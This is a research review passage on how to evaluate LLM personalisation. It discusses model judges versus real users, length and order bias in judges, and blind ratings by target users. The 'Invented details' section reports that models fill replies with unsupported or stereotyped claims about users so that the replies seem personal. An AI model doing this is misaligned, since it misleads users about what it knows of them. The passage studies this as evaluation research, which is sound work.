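In March 2026, Balepur and colleagues compared model judges with the intended users of their tool, MyScholarQA. The tool infers a profile from papers a researcher has selected, proposes ways to adapt a literature report to that profile, and then writes the report. In tests with simulated users, a model judge that saw the profile chose the personalised proposals over generic ones 91 to 95% of the time. In a pilot, five real users liked about 60% of each kind.

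In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the tool in 90-minute interviews, choosing their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they rated, which included profile statements, proposals and parts of the reports. From their complaints, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common faults that the earlier automated tests had missed, such as profiles that used the wrong terms for a person's field and proposals that were too narrow.

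They then tested whether model judges could have caught these faults. Four models received the same material as the user, a definition of the fault and six examples, and had to predict whether the user was satisfied. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which was right two thirds of the time because the test contained two outputs that a user liked for each one that the same user disliked.

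The test was harder because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output. A judge trained on more data might do better. But a judge of personalisation has to tell apart similar texts that the same person liked and disliked.

The 73% doesn't measure a user-specific gain, because the participants knew the tool was adapting to them, could correct their profiles, and never rated a report based on another researcher's papers.

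### Invented details

A reply can also sound personal because the model has made up facts about the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift. A separate model checked 143,616 claims about these people against the three facts. In a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

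Between 35 and 49% of each model's claims did so, with an average of 41.6%. This consisted of 31.1% with no basis at all and 10.5% that relied on stereotypes about, say, the person's job. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the person had revealed. (The rest were reasonable inferences.)

The tasks partly explain the high rates of unsupported claims. The rate was 27% for choosing a gift but 59% for describing the person's apartment, which nobody could do from three facts about work and hobbies. An ordinary request for advice might produce far fewer unsupported claims. But the study shows that personal detail in an answer is poor evidence that a model has used someone's data.

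A profile-blind judge can't tell an invented detail from a real one. The crossed test removes the advantage of details unrelated to the profile, since they should be equally convincing under a true profile and a scrambled one. The advantage of stereotypes is harder to remove. If the writer and the judge both assume that software engineers like indie rock, the reply will win more often under the true profile, even if this engineer hates indie rock. Spohn and colleagues prevent this by using arbitrary preferences, which make a stereotype as likely to be wrong as right.

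### Length and style

In Hong and colleagues' study, six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter replies when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its replies, the less often the judge preferred them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven). GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that didn't systematically shorten its replies, and the only one whose personalised replies won in all five feedback groups. With only seven assistants, this pattern could have other causes, but some of the apparent harm from personalisation may come from the replies being shorter.

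A simple check is to compare only replies of similar length. Shen and colleagues did this with two simulated readers, a children's librarian and a literary editor, keeping only pairs of stories whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The librarian's model won 54 of 55 comparisons when the librarian judged and 5 of 49 when the editor did. When the researchers also matched the stories on reading difficulty, it won 33 of 33 with the librarian judging and 3 of 34 with the editor. So the two readers' preferences involved more than length and simple wording.

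But matching on length, like matching on topic, can remove a real preference, such as Ana's for short replies, so it makes sense to report results with and without the matching. The crossed test also helps, because a judge's general liking for long replies affects the results under every profile, while Ana's preference for short ones should affect only the results under hers.

The order of the replies can also affect the verdict. When Hong and colleagues reversed the order, their judge's verdict changed in 9.3% of comparisons, so they ran every comparison both ways and averaged the results.

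### Blind ratings by the target users

The strongest check is to have the target users rate the answers without knowing how the model produced them. Each user supplies some new questions. The model answers each question three times, prompted once with the user's own examples, once with a shared set and once with a matched donor's examples. The user then compares the answers in random order.

Even when the labels are hidden, a reply's content can reveal its source. A user who sees their own cat mentioned will know that the reply is personalised, and a reply that mentions a stranger's cat will lose for reasons unrelated to taste. At least one version of the test should therefore forbid such personal details in every condition.

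Most existing studies with real users don't test replies based on other people's data. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants compared personalised and non-personalised replies in random order and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. Like FSPO's human study, this study can't show whether another person's data would have worked as well. *Less Is Personal* combines swaps between users with blind human ratings, but the LaMP users are known only from their records, so the raters were presumably other people.

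People may also prefer one kind of reply in a direct comparison without being more satisfied with it over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over five sessions with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that used their survey answers, or one that wasn't personalised. Neither kind of personalisation made people like the chatbot more. The differences from the non-personalised group were −0.06 and −0.04 standard deviations.

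The groups did differ in how far people took the chatbot's advice, even in the first session, when the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember. *Tailored to you* suggests that the difference may come from that chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies, which the control chatbot lacked. A better control would use the same instructions with another person's data.
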